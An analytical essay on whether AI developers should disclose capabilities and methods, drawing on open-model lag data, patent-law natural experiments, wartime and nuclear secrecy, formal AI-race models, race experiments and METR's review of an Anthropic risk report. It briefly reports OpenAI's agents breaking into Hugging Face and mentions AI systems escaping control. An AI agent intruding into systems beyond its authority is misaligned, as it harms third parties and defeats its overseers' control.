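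In the same benchmark analysis, more than a year passed before an open model, Meta's Llama-3-405B, matched GPT-4. That was at least three times as long as DeepSeek took to match OpenAI's reasoning model. OpenAI had kept its methods secret both times, so secrecy does not explain the difference. Cost is a likely reason, because matching GPT-4 meant paying for a very large initial training run, whereas DeepSeek could add reasoning to a base model it had already trained.

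### What the lag of open-weight models can tell us

Researchers now regularly measure such intervals for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that these models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index of general capability. That gap is similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points.

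Other measurements give broadly similar answers, with some exceptions. Using a different index, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) looked up when a closed model first reached an open model's score. By this method, the open model GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4, though the best closed model of the day was well ahead of both. The lag was about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, which Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The newsletter Interconnects AI suggests this may be because Chinese developers can keep up on any task that somebody can turn into a benchmark or a close imitation of one.

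Comparisons between individual models are less reliable than the averages. In Epoch AI's data, the open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, with an uncertainty range from 148.4 to 159.3. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150.0, and GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi K2.6, scored 158.2. Both scores fall within Kimi K2.6's range, so its score alone is consistent with a lag of eight months or no lag. Some of the error may affect all the models alike, which would make the comparison more reliable than the range suggests.

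A short lag between a developer and its rivals does not show how much disclosure sped the rivals up. The lag shows when a rival arrived, but the calculation also needs the date it would have arrived without the disclosure. In the invented example, a rival that copies a published method arrives after 5 months. Publication sped it up by 4 months if it would have needed 9 alone, and made no difference if it would have needed 5. Because the observed lag is the same in both cases, people can read it either way. Someone who favours secrecy may say that rivals are close because developers reveal too much, while someone who favours openness may say that rivals are close even though developers reveal so little.

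Information also spreads in ways that a publication policy does not control. Researchers take what they know to new jobs, and secrets leak. Several developers may find the same idea at about the same time because they read the same literature and face the same problems. Rivals can also train a model on the outputs of a better one, a technique called distillation. This worries the leading American companies enough that they have begun to cooperate against it. Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese 'distillation'* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information to detect distillation attempts.

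The lag does not show that followers learned anything from the leader, because better hardware makes old achievements cheaper for everybody. Cottier estimates that the final training run of GPT-3 cost about $12 million in computing power, while Meta's replica two years later cost $1.7 million, in part because its chips could be up to six times as efficient. A rival that only waited for prices to fall would also show a steady lag.

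Even so, the followers are closer to the leaders than expected from the difference in spending. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined. Falling prices alone seem unlikely to close that gap in four months, so the followers probably also relied on some mixture of borrowed ideas, distillation and independent talent. To find out how much each contributed, researchers could compare how long rivals took to match three kinds of capability: those the leaders explained, those they sold without explanation, and those they used only internally, which rivals could not distill. If rivals took equally long to match the first two kinds, the explanations would not have helped them much.

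The leading companies already keep most of their training methods secret, and the best open-weight developers still match their models about four months later, or perhaps seven or eight if public benchmarks overstate the open models' performance. As with o1, publishing every method on the day of a model's release could save these developers at most that much time. It could save them more if the leaders published each method as soon as they found it, which may be long before they release a model that uses it. This larger saving is possible in the case of Anthropic's redactions, because METR's data covered unreleased models and work in progress.

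### When a law made inventors publish earlier

Unlike AI, other fields have had changes in secrecy that the inventors did not choose. Until 2000, the American patent office disclosed an application only when it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. The American Inventor's Protection Act then required the office to publish, after 18 months, most applications filed on or after 29 November 2000. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had written to the Senate to oppose the rule, which they thought would harm inventors and stifle new inventions.

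Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, used the change in the law as a natural experiment. They matched each of 316,563 American patents with a European patent for the same invention. The European office had always published after 18 months, so a change that affected only the American patents was probably due to the law.

After the law, the American patents received 14.7 percent more citations from later patents over ten years, compared with their European twins. Their first few citations also came 25 to 29 percent sooner after the application date, which would be roughly eight months on a typical wait of about thirty months. The law brought disclosure forward by about two years according to the working paper, or by 1.5 years according to the version Hegde and colleagues published in 2023. On these figures, each extra month of secrecy had delayed later inventors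 by about half a month or less.

That ratio is suggestive, but a developer should not rely on it. The European twin was already public, so the comparison measures only the added effect of publishing in the United States and probably underestimates the effect of full secrecy. Hegde and colleagues found larger effects on citation counts when they used Japanese twins, which English-speaking inventors could not easily read. The comparison is also biased in the other direction, because nobody can cite an application while it is secret. Some of the shorter wait may therefore reflect earlier citation rather than earlier invention.

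The law also changed what inventors worked on. Moderately related patents became more alike, the most similar ones became slightly less alike, and inventors abandoned fewer applications. They apparently used the earlier disclosure to build on other people's work and avoid repeating it. This is the best evidence here that disclosure changes the direction of research. It partly supports and partly weakens the race argument, because rivals waste less effort but are also less likely to pursue exactly the same goal.

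Firms in fields where disclosure came about 16 months earlier increased their research spending by 4 percent relative to less affected firms. *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* (Hegde and Luo, 2018) found that biomedical companies licensed inventions about ten months sooner after the law took effect. Earlier publication helped inventors find customers and partners, and it seems to have encouraged investment.

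AI developers might react differently. A patent gives the inventor a temporary monopoly in return for disclosure, and the 1999 law let inventors claim royalties for the months between publication and grant. A company that posts its training method online gets nothing comparable. The average patent is also far less sensitive than a method for speeding up AI research. Hegde and colleagues found stronger effects in fields where more applicants gave up foreign protection to keep their applications secret, so the effect on rivals is probably larger for the kind of information that developers most want to withhold.

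The effect of disclosure also depends on who reads it. *Patents and Knowledge Diffusion*, a study of the same law, found that citations rose but that the additional knowledge stayed within areas that inventors already followed and could use. This fits the GPT-3 case, in which Google and DeepMind could act on a new insight within months while organisations without the hardware could not. Most of the speed-up from an AI developer's disclosure would probably go to its few closest competitors, the ones the race argument is about.

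### Inventions that the US government kept secret

In July 1940 the US Congress authorised the patent office to order inventors to keep their applications secret if disclosure might harm public safety or defence. The office issued about 11,200 orders during the Second World War, on subjects that included radar, cryptography and synthetic materials. From 1941, violators faced up to two years in prison. At the end of November 1945 the office lifted nearly all the remaining orders, so an invention from 1940 might have been secret for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months.

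*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) used this difference to measure the effect of longer secrecy, comparing secret patents with ordinary ones from the same year and field. Among firms outside the wartime research programme, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940. The gap came from inventions that followed three or four years after the original, then faded. Gross concludes that secrecy deprived the field of a generation of follow-on inventions but did not make anyone forget the originals. For the race argument, this means secrecy delayed followers without stopping them.

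He found no such effect for firms that held government research contracts, perhaps partly because they could ask permission to disclose secret inventions to reliable people, especially military suppliers.

Gross also tested whether the secrecy orders kept the inventions out of public view, and they seem to have done so. He collected new technical words from the titles of patents filed during the war and counted how often they appeared in other patents and in a large collection of scanned books. Before 1945, words from secret patents were no more common than before the war, relative to words from ordinary patents. Their use jumped in 1945 and stayed higher for at least a decade.

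This shows that secrecy can last for years, but under conditions that no AI company can reproduce. The government could imprison people who revealed the secret inventions, and the owners could not freely sell them. An AI developer wants millions of customers to use its product, and its employees can leave for a competitor. The word counts also measure only what became public, so they would miss a design that a foreign power had obtained through spies and kept secret.

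### The physicists who stopped publishing

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and for the next year physicists in several countries published what they learned about it. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who feared a German bomb, asked his colleagues to withhold their results. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused, and in spring 1939 it reported that splitting uranium releases extra neutrons, which a chain reaction would need. American physicists did not agree on a voluntary system for withholding papers on the subject until 1940.

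In 1940, Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, helped discover that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously. In early 1942, while serving in the air force, he looked through foreign journals in a Voronezh library for responses to the discovery. He found almost nothing on fission, and the field's leading researchers had stopped publishing on it. Flerov took the silence as a sign that they were working on a weapon, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging that the Soviet Union build one too.

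How much Flerov's letter sped up the Soviet bomb programme is uncertain. When he wrote it, Soviet intelligence already had a British report on the feasibility of a bomb, and Stalin approved a modest research effort in September 1942. But Flerov had worked out the most important fact, that serious people thought a bomb was possible, without seeing any secret document.

The same withholding may have worked well against Germany. At Szilard's urging, Enrico Fermi did not publish his measurements showing that graphite could slow neutrons in a reactor without absorbing too many of them. In 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe tested graphite that was probably impure and concluded that it was unsuitable. The German project then depended on heavy water, which was very scarce. Fermi's figures might have corrected the mistake, although cost also influenced the German choice.

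Withholding therefore protected a measurement that a rival could have copied, but the gap in the journals revealed that the goal was worth pursuing. Flerov could draw his conclusion because the physicists had published constantly until they stopped. An AI company that has never described its training methods reveals little by staying silent. Anthropic's redactions of November 2026 revealed more, because competitors could tell from METR's headline result that there was something specific to look for.

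## How knowledge of rivals changes the care developers take

News about a rival can change how careful a developer is, even if it contains nothing the developer could copy. In two mathematical models of this effect, a developer that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to be less careful, but the models differ on how often sharing information makes a race more dangerous. Evidence on how people behave in real or simulated races is much thinner, and almost none of it comes from AI companies.

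### A race in which care costs speed

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of care, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Care slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

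A safe AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a rival whose AI is safe gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team does not mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities. If the stronger team takes care s, the weaker one can overtake it only by taking less care than s minus the gap between their capabilities. Winning in this way is worth at most s − gap to the weaker team, because that is the chance that its AI will be safe. Staying behind is worth (1 − e) × s. Overtaking is therefore not worth the risk as long as s − gap is no greater than (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to:

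s ≤ gap / e

The leader takes as much care as it can without tempting the other team to overtake. Its care is the gap divided by e if the gap is smaller than e, and 1 if the gap is larger.

With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, for example, the leader's care is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. The weaker team gains nothing by overtaking. To win, it would have to lower its own care to just under 0.2, which would make winning worth about 0.2 to it, and it already expects 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 from staying behind. If the gap were only 0.1, the leader's care would fall to 0.2 and the chance of disaster would rise to 80 percent. If the gap were 0.5 or more, the leader could be completely careful.

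### What happens when teams know more

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability, and teams that do not know even that.

Two teams that know nothing face the same incentives, so they choose the same level of care, s. If one team lowers its care by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the chance of disaster also rises by ε in the half of cases the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance at s = μ/(2e), so each team chooses that level, or full care if the formula gives more than 1.

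If each of the two teams knows only its own capability, its care is c/(1 + e), again up to a maximum of 1. In this case the weak teams take the least care, because a team's own carelessness hurts it only if it wins, and a weak team would rarely win by being careful.

The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
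|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The zero in the first row lies exactly on a boundary, so raising enmity from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the risk for two teams that know nothing from 0 to 17 percent.

In their abstract, Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. The table supports only part of this, because although knowing nothing is always safest, in the first and last rows teams that already know their own capability become safer when they also learn everyone else's. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge later in the paper that which level of knowledge is safer depends on enmity and μ.

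The last two columns matter most for a decision about disclosure, because an AI developer usually knows a good deal about its own systems and would learn about other developers' systems from publication. Armstrong and colleagues argued in 2013 that AI teams were effectively ignorant of their own capability, since nobody knew how hard AI was to build or which approach would succeed. This is less true of companies that can track their models' progress on a curve, although they still do not know how far they have to go.

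The danger comes from close races when all information is public, and from races with a weak winner when teams know only their own strength. As μ grows, races with a weak winner become rare faster than close races do, which is why public information is more dangerous in the two rows where μ is 2.

These percentages are not forecasts. When μ is 1, the least capable team can match the most capable one by taking no precautions. No university group could catch up with OpenAI that way, so a larger μ is probably more realistic. A larger μ lowers the risk in every column but makes the model's results more favourable to secrecy.

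### When luck also decides the race

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model of two competing states, a higher score raises the chance of winning by an amount that depends on the race's decisiveness, m. A state whose score is higher by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−m × d)). If m is 0, both states have an equal chance of winning, whatever their scores. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time when m is 1, 77 percent when m is 6, and 98 percent when m is 20.

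When decisiveness is low, cutting corners gains a competitor so little that both are careful, whatever they know about each other. Risk rises with decisiveness in almost every case. At middling levels, risk is highest when each side knows only its own capability. Public knowledge is the most dangerous only when decisiveness and enmity are both high. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with enmity of 0.9 and μ of 1.44, public knowledge becomes the most dangerous at a decisiveness of 6.

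When capabilities are public, competitors who are far apart have less reason to race, but those who are close may both drop their precautions to gain a small edge. As luck becomes more important, a small edge helps less, so close competitors who know they are close quickly become more careful. Competitors who know only their own capability become careful more slowly, because the weak ones keep taking risks.

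A decisiveness of 6 is easier to interpret as a change in the chance of winning. Under the model's formula, if one of two equally capable developers lowers its care by 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 65 percent when decisiveness is 6, but only to 52 percent when decisiveness is 1. So on these assumptions, anyone who claims that publicity is the most dangerous option has to believe that a fairly small cut in precautions would make a developer almost twice as likely to win as an equally capable rival. That might be true near the end of a very close race, but it seems a lot to assume about an ordinary product launch.

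In a plain-language summary of their paper, Emery-Xu and colleagues cited AI companies as evidence against the earlier model, because these companies regularly published capability results and still invested heavily in safety research. The example is weak. The companies may have been careful because the prize seemed distant, and they have since become much more secretive about their methods. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn against relying too much on any one model, including their own.

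Neither model quite describes a decision like Anthropic's. Both compare a world where all developers learn each other's capabilities with one where none do, but a company that publishes its results informs its rivals without learning about them. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave voluntary disclosure to future research. Both models also treat capabilities as fixed, so they apply to sharing information about how capable a developer is, but not to sharing methods, which would change the gap between developers.

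### When the loser can cause the disaster

In the basic version of both models, only the winner's care affects the chance of disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a version in which the loser's care affects it. The more the loser's care counts, the less care both sides take and the greater the risk, whatever they know about each other.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare this to a problem with public goods such as clean air. Each side's care slows only itself, but some of the benefit goes to its rival. When enmity is 0.9, nobody knows anyone's capability and both sides' care counts equally, each side takes only 55 percent as much care as when only the winner's care mattered. This figure doesn't apply if a side would previously have taken more than the maximum care had that been possible. Weak competitors become more careful in this version, because their behaviour matters even if they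 lose, but not by enough to offset the drop in care among the others.

AI resembles this version more than the basic one. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, when nobody had won a race, and a company in third place could have had the same accident. The paper uses "safety sharing" to mean the shared burden, not developers sharing safety techniques, so the term does not imply that sharing techniques is dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest giving the leading developer safety knowledge so that it is less tempted to neglect its share of the work.

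### Measuring where AI stands

Determining which case applies to AI first requires knowing how reliably better work leads to an earlier finish. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest inferring this from how certain the participants are. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so extra effort might easily have been wasted. By 1942, the American government could forecast fairly accurately how long the remaining work would take. It then spent far more, and in 1945 went ahead with the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller had worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

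The evidence for AI is mixed. OpenAI can chart its log-perplexity smoothly over several years, but Pachocki does not know which abilities the next improvement will bring. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned in 2023 that hype about rapid, certain progress could make a race riskier, and they cited experts who thought transformative AI was decades away. Many experts have since shortened their estimates, as Rendall and colleagues note, so the warning has less force now. Counting how often the developer that spent most on a generation of models also produced the best one would be a better measure than anyone's confidence.

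The models treat the value of finishing first as part of enmity, separate from decisiveness. A developer can mind losing because it fears the winner or because second place is worth little. Second place now seems to be worth quite a lot, since companies with weaker AI models still attract customers. That could change if AI systems take over most AI research and a lead of a few months grows by itself.

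It would also help to know how the delay from testing and safeguards compares with how far ahead the leader is, since a developer gains from skipping them only if that changes who finishes first. Developers know how long their own precautions take, but outsiders usually do not.

In every column of the table, five teams are also more dangerous than two. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide their resources between speed and safety, and finds that splitting the same total resources among more companies moves money from safety to speed. A disclosure that helped new companies enter could therefore reduce care even if existing rivals learned nothing from it.

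Publishing information changes rivals' behaviour only if it changes what they believe. If Anthropic's staff had already guessed to within a few weeks how far along OpenAI was, the scores OpenAI published in November 2026 are very unlikely to have made them less careful. Anthropic's internal forecasts from before then would show how accurate their guesses were.

### What volunteers did in a simulated race

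Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited volunteers through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and 340 people completed the experiment. They played in pairs, with each player representing a company in a technological race. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and also paid more in that round. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

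A winner could also lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always chose Safe would keep about 59 units each. With the 90 percent maximum, two who always chose Unsafe would keep about 7 each on average. But under the same maximum, a player whose rival always chose Safe could take the whole prize by choosing Unsafe just once, with a 10 percent risk of losing everything.

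After the first round, players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent group after seeing how the first players had behaved. They had predicted in advance that players would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60 percent, but players were not. A player's general willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, also did not predict how that player behaved in the race.

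The finding in the paper's title comes from unplanned analyses. The clearest pattern was that players copied each other. A player who had just chosen Safe had almost twice the odds of switching to Unsafe if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis did not account for players' first choices (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate was in the opposite direction, with those further ahead slightly more likely to choose it again, perhaps because their earlier Unsafe choices had put them ahead.

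The experiment cannot show whether secrecy would have made players more careful, because they all saw their rival's choices and progress throughout. To test this, researchers would have to hide that information from some pairs. The race was also extremely decisive, since a lead of half a step won the whole prize. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect public information to do the most damage in races like this, if enmity is also high.

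The copying worked in both directions, so players were also more likely to switch to Safe after their rival had chosen it. A developer that lets rivals see its precautions may therefore encourage them to take precautions too, which is a reason to publish safety information even in a close race.

### What biologists did in a real one

Structural biologists work out the shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. They usually have to deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that also records the quality of each result, such as how well the proposed shape fits the measurements. Scientists also report when they take a sample to a synchrotron, a machine that produces intense X-rays, as Clancy explains in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*. Economists can thus see how many teams were working on the same protein.

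Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, found that proteins with greater scientific potential attracted more competition, and that teams determined their structures faster and less well. They estimated the cost of improving the poor results since the Protein Data Bank opened in 1971 at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion.

Hill and Stein found that the tendency for work on important proteins to be lower in quality was weaker among scientists whose jobs depend less on publishing first. If the only cause were that important proteins are harder to study, the tendency should have been just as strong among these scientists. This is good evidence that the rivalry itself made people less careful.

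The biologists hurried even though being beaten to publication was not catastrophic for them. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams whose rivals published first received 21 percent fewer citations. An AI race may therefore affect how much care developers take even if the prize is not enormous.

The study is much less helpful for the claim that disclosure makes this worse. In Hill and Stein's model, scientists weigh the benefit of improving their work against the risk that someone else will publish first. They can hurry without news of any rivals, because they expect a valuable project to attract them. AI companies may do the same. Everyone in the industry knows that automating AI research would be valuable, so a company may assume that others are working on it whether or not Anthropic publishes its figures.

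### How far these people resemble AI companies

Fernández Domingos and Han's volunteers spent about twenty minutes playing for a few pounds. They had no reputation to protect, no lawyers or regulators to worry about, and no colleagues who might object. Earlier tournament experiments, typically with students, have the same limits. According to Fernández Domingos and Han, people in those experiments often took more risks when they had little chance of winning or when the winner took most of the prize, though the effect depended on the details. Such studies can show that incentives alone are enough to make some people careless, but they cannot measure how large the effect would be in a company with thousands of staff and a safety department.

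The volunteers may even have been more careful than a company facing the same odds would be, because a player who took a risk bore all the harm from a setback. An AI developer that caused a disaster would bear only part of the harm, and everyone else would bear the rest.

The biologists are a better comparison in some ways. They are professionals who balance speed against quality over months or years, and their careers depend on the outcome. But a poor protein structure does not injure anyone, and another team can improve it later. A developer that takes seriously the danger of its system escaping control has a much stronger reason not to rush.

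*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a simulation game in which people played governments and AI developers. A race usually developed, and players running companies tended to stress safety to governments while often giving it low priority internally. These findings rest on the recollections of three people who ran the game, and they may partly reflect its rules or what players thought a race should look like. I would treat them as a reason to be wary of companies' public statements about safety, but not as evidence of how companies behave.

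AI companies' own records would be much better evidence. They would show how many days a company spent testing each model before launch, which tests it dropped, and whether either changed after a rival's surprise announcement. An outside evaluator could collect these figures from several companies without publishing their methods. Existing public figures do not separate the effect of rivalry from other influences. For instance, OpenAI's documented safety work grew during 2026 despite the race, but the company had also just had a serious accident.

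### When developers misjudge a rival

A developer usually has some idea of where its rivals stand, so a disclosure mostly corrects a guess. The effect on how much care the developer takes then depends on whether it had overestimated or underestimated its rivals.

Suppose two developers with enmity of 0.5 believe the gap between them is 0.1 when it is really 0.4. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's level of care is 0.2, and learning the truth would raise it to 0.8. If the developers believe the gap is 0.4 when it is really 0.1, learning the truth would lower the leader's care from 0.8 to 0.2. People who make the race argument usually have in mind developers who overestimate the gap, but underestimating it is just as possible.

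Emery-Xu and colleagues give historical examples of both. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The United States responded by rapidly building more missiles. By 1961 it had learned that the Soviet Union had only four long-range missiles to the United States' 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that honest Soviet disclosure might have prevented a dangerous race.

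The American government made the opposite mistake before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. It had underestimated Soviet progress and did not treat its own satellite programme as urgent. It hurried after Sputnik, and one American launch failed in December before another succeeded in January 1958. South Africa avoided provoking a similar reaction by building its nuclear weapons in secret.

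These cases suggest that countries hurry when they learn a rival is strong more reliably than they slow down when they learn it is weak. The United States knew by 1961 that it was well ahead in missiles, yet it had more than 1,000 of them by 1965. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. But Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, notes in a book cited by Emery-Xu and colleagues that the American project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany's defeat had become apparent. By then the project had money, staff and momentum. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose all these cases to fit their model, and a count of missiles measures speed more than care, so the pattern is only suggestive.

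News of a large gap also affects the developer that is behind. It may give up, as most countries have done with nuclear weapons, or it may take more risks. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a country that is behind does not use a risky technology before it has caught up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or it is not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe an earlier version of that work in which a larger gap lowers the risk when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high. A disclosure that lets the leader relax could therefore make a very hostile rival more reckless.

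Overestimating a rival may be a real problem in AI. Rendall and colleagues argue that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", although many American politicians and executives speak as if a race with China were under way. If they are right, better information about Chinese plans would remove one reason American developers have to hurry, but it would not reduce competition among the American companies.

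Anthropic did not redact METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, the fact most likely to change a rival's view of the gap. A rival that had assumed Anthropic was moving even faster could safely relax, while one that had thought itself level with Anthropic might cut corners to keep up. Anthropic has not said which reaction it expected. A developer that wants to keep rivals careful by withholding its position needs at least a rough idea of what they already believe.

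## What is lost when information is withheld

A developer that keeps information from its rivals usually keeps it from outside researchers, regulators and the public as well. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard way of training language models on human feedback, argued that sharing what these models can do lowers the risk from powerful AI, even if it also draws investment into the field. At the time he ran the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team, later METR, had just described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude without publishing transcripts or details of how it had set the models up. Christiano thought the team should eventually share considerably more.

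### Christiano's two grounds

Christiano's first reason was that society would handle the risks better if people understood what AI systems can do and how quickly that is changing.

Christiano's second reason concerned language model agents, programs that call a language model repeatedly to plan a task, use tools and check the results. He thought speeding up their development was neutral and perhaps good. Agents work in steps that a person can read, which he considered safer than training a system end to end, where the developer rewards the final result and cannot easily see how the system reached it. He also thought agents were weak mainly because companies had invested so little in them. He expected that investment to come later anyway, so progress now would use up the easy improvements and leave less room for a sudden jump.

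Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Christiano posted the argument, rejected the second ground. He expected companies to improve agents by training them end to end, which would make them hard to audit. Events have partly supported both men. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, reports that by October 2025 developers were training all major general-purpose models with reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning. This is much as Habryka expected. But these models still write out much of their reasoning in words, and Christiano had offered to bet that models would gain more and more from doing so.

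Habryka still thought it was good overall to share information about capabilities. This is consistent, because Christiano considered either of his two independent grounds sufficient. Someone who thinks all acceleration is harmful can accept the first ground if the speed-up is small enough that the understanding gained outweighs the harm. That ground is strongest for test results and weakest for training methods, which can save a rival a lot of time while telling the public little about what a system can do.

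Measuring capabilities can also create them, because evaluators sometimes have to build a better agent than anyone has before to find out what a model can do. One reader of Christiano's post thought it was important to consider what other people would do anyway. In 2023 an anonymous user had told an agent called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity. Testing something similar under controlled conditions does little harm if people are about to try it anyway, but building a much better version that nobody would otherwise have tried might do a lot of harm. The reader admitted that evaluators often can't tell in advance which situation they are in.

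### What thirty specialists thought

Later in 2023, Ajeya Cotra, who made grants at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wanted to pay researchers to measure what systems built from language models can do in the real world. She expected this to bring superhuman AI closer, for instance by revealing commercial uses. But she thought it would do more good than harm, because the measurements would convince people that powerful AI was near, if it was, and make it possible to tie precautions to measured capabilities.

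Cotra was worried about the unilateralist's curse. When many people can each do something alone, the person who most overestimates its benefits is the one likely to do it, even if most of the others think it harmful. To check whether she was that person, she wrote to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time on reducing existential risk from AI for several years. She asked whether the funding programme would be positive or negative, ignoring what else the money could do. Of the 30 who replied, 25 said it was positive or leaned that way, one leaned negative, and four had no idea.

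The survey was a reasonable test for the unilateralist's curse. Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had been opposed, 25 of the 47, or 53 percent, would still have been in favour. Most respondents said they had thought about the question for themselves.

Cotra's survey is much weaker evidence about what sharing information does. She chose the recipients herself, although she tried to include people from different schools of thought. Her email began by saying that she wanted to launch the programme, and the replies were not anonymous. One critic pointed out that she had considerable influence over funding in the field and said an independent party should have run the survey. The recipients had also read many of the same arguments, so thirty similar answers are much weaker evidence than thirty independent ones. Nobody asked them for predictions that Cotra could check later, such as how much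 sooner a particular company would launch an agent.

Despite the agreement, 11 of the 30 were torn when asked for their first instinct. Habryka leaned positive, but said he would object if the money paid for a $5 million training run to make models better at acting as agents. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answered that he had no idea. He thought evaluations had a good chance of giving people a false sense of security, and he saw no workable plan for what to do once they revealed a danger. This second objection applies to openness in general, since the public gains little from a warning if nobody acts on it.

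### Errors that only an insider can see

The most direct benefit of openness is that other people can find mistakes. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report in which it argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker one, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR reviewed the report in May and wrote that it did not adequately support this conclusion.

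Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, but METR thought the results were weak evidence about the level of risk. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, the questions were badly framed, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also objected that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative when summarising the results, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially, and so add to the danger, well before it could do all the work.

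METR still agreed that the risk was very low, though it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report. By May it had also tested the model itself, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any important field. Anthropic had therefore reached what METR considered the right conclusion without good enough evidence. That did no harm in this case, but a company that reasons the same way about a more capable model might make a harmful mistake.

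Any careful reader of the public report could have noticed that it ignored partial automation. Finding the miscounted answer probably required the survey data, which Anthropic had shown METR but not the public. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied substantially on such nonpublic evidence, including internal tests of AI research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

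In defence of withholding, METR found the error without the survey becoming public and expected Anthropic to revise the report in response, so confidential review can evidently correct some errors. Confidential review is less reliable when the evidence is ambiguous. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine them. More readers would probably have helped, because an outside specialist might have recognised a pattern that METR's small team had not seen before.

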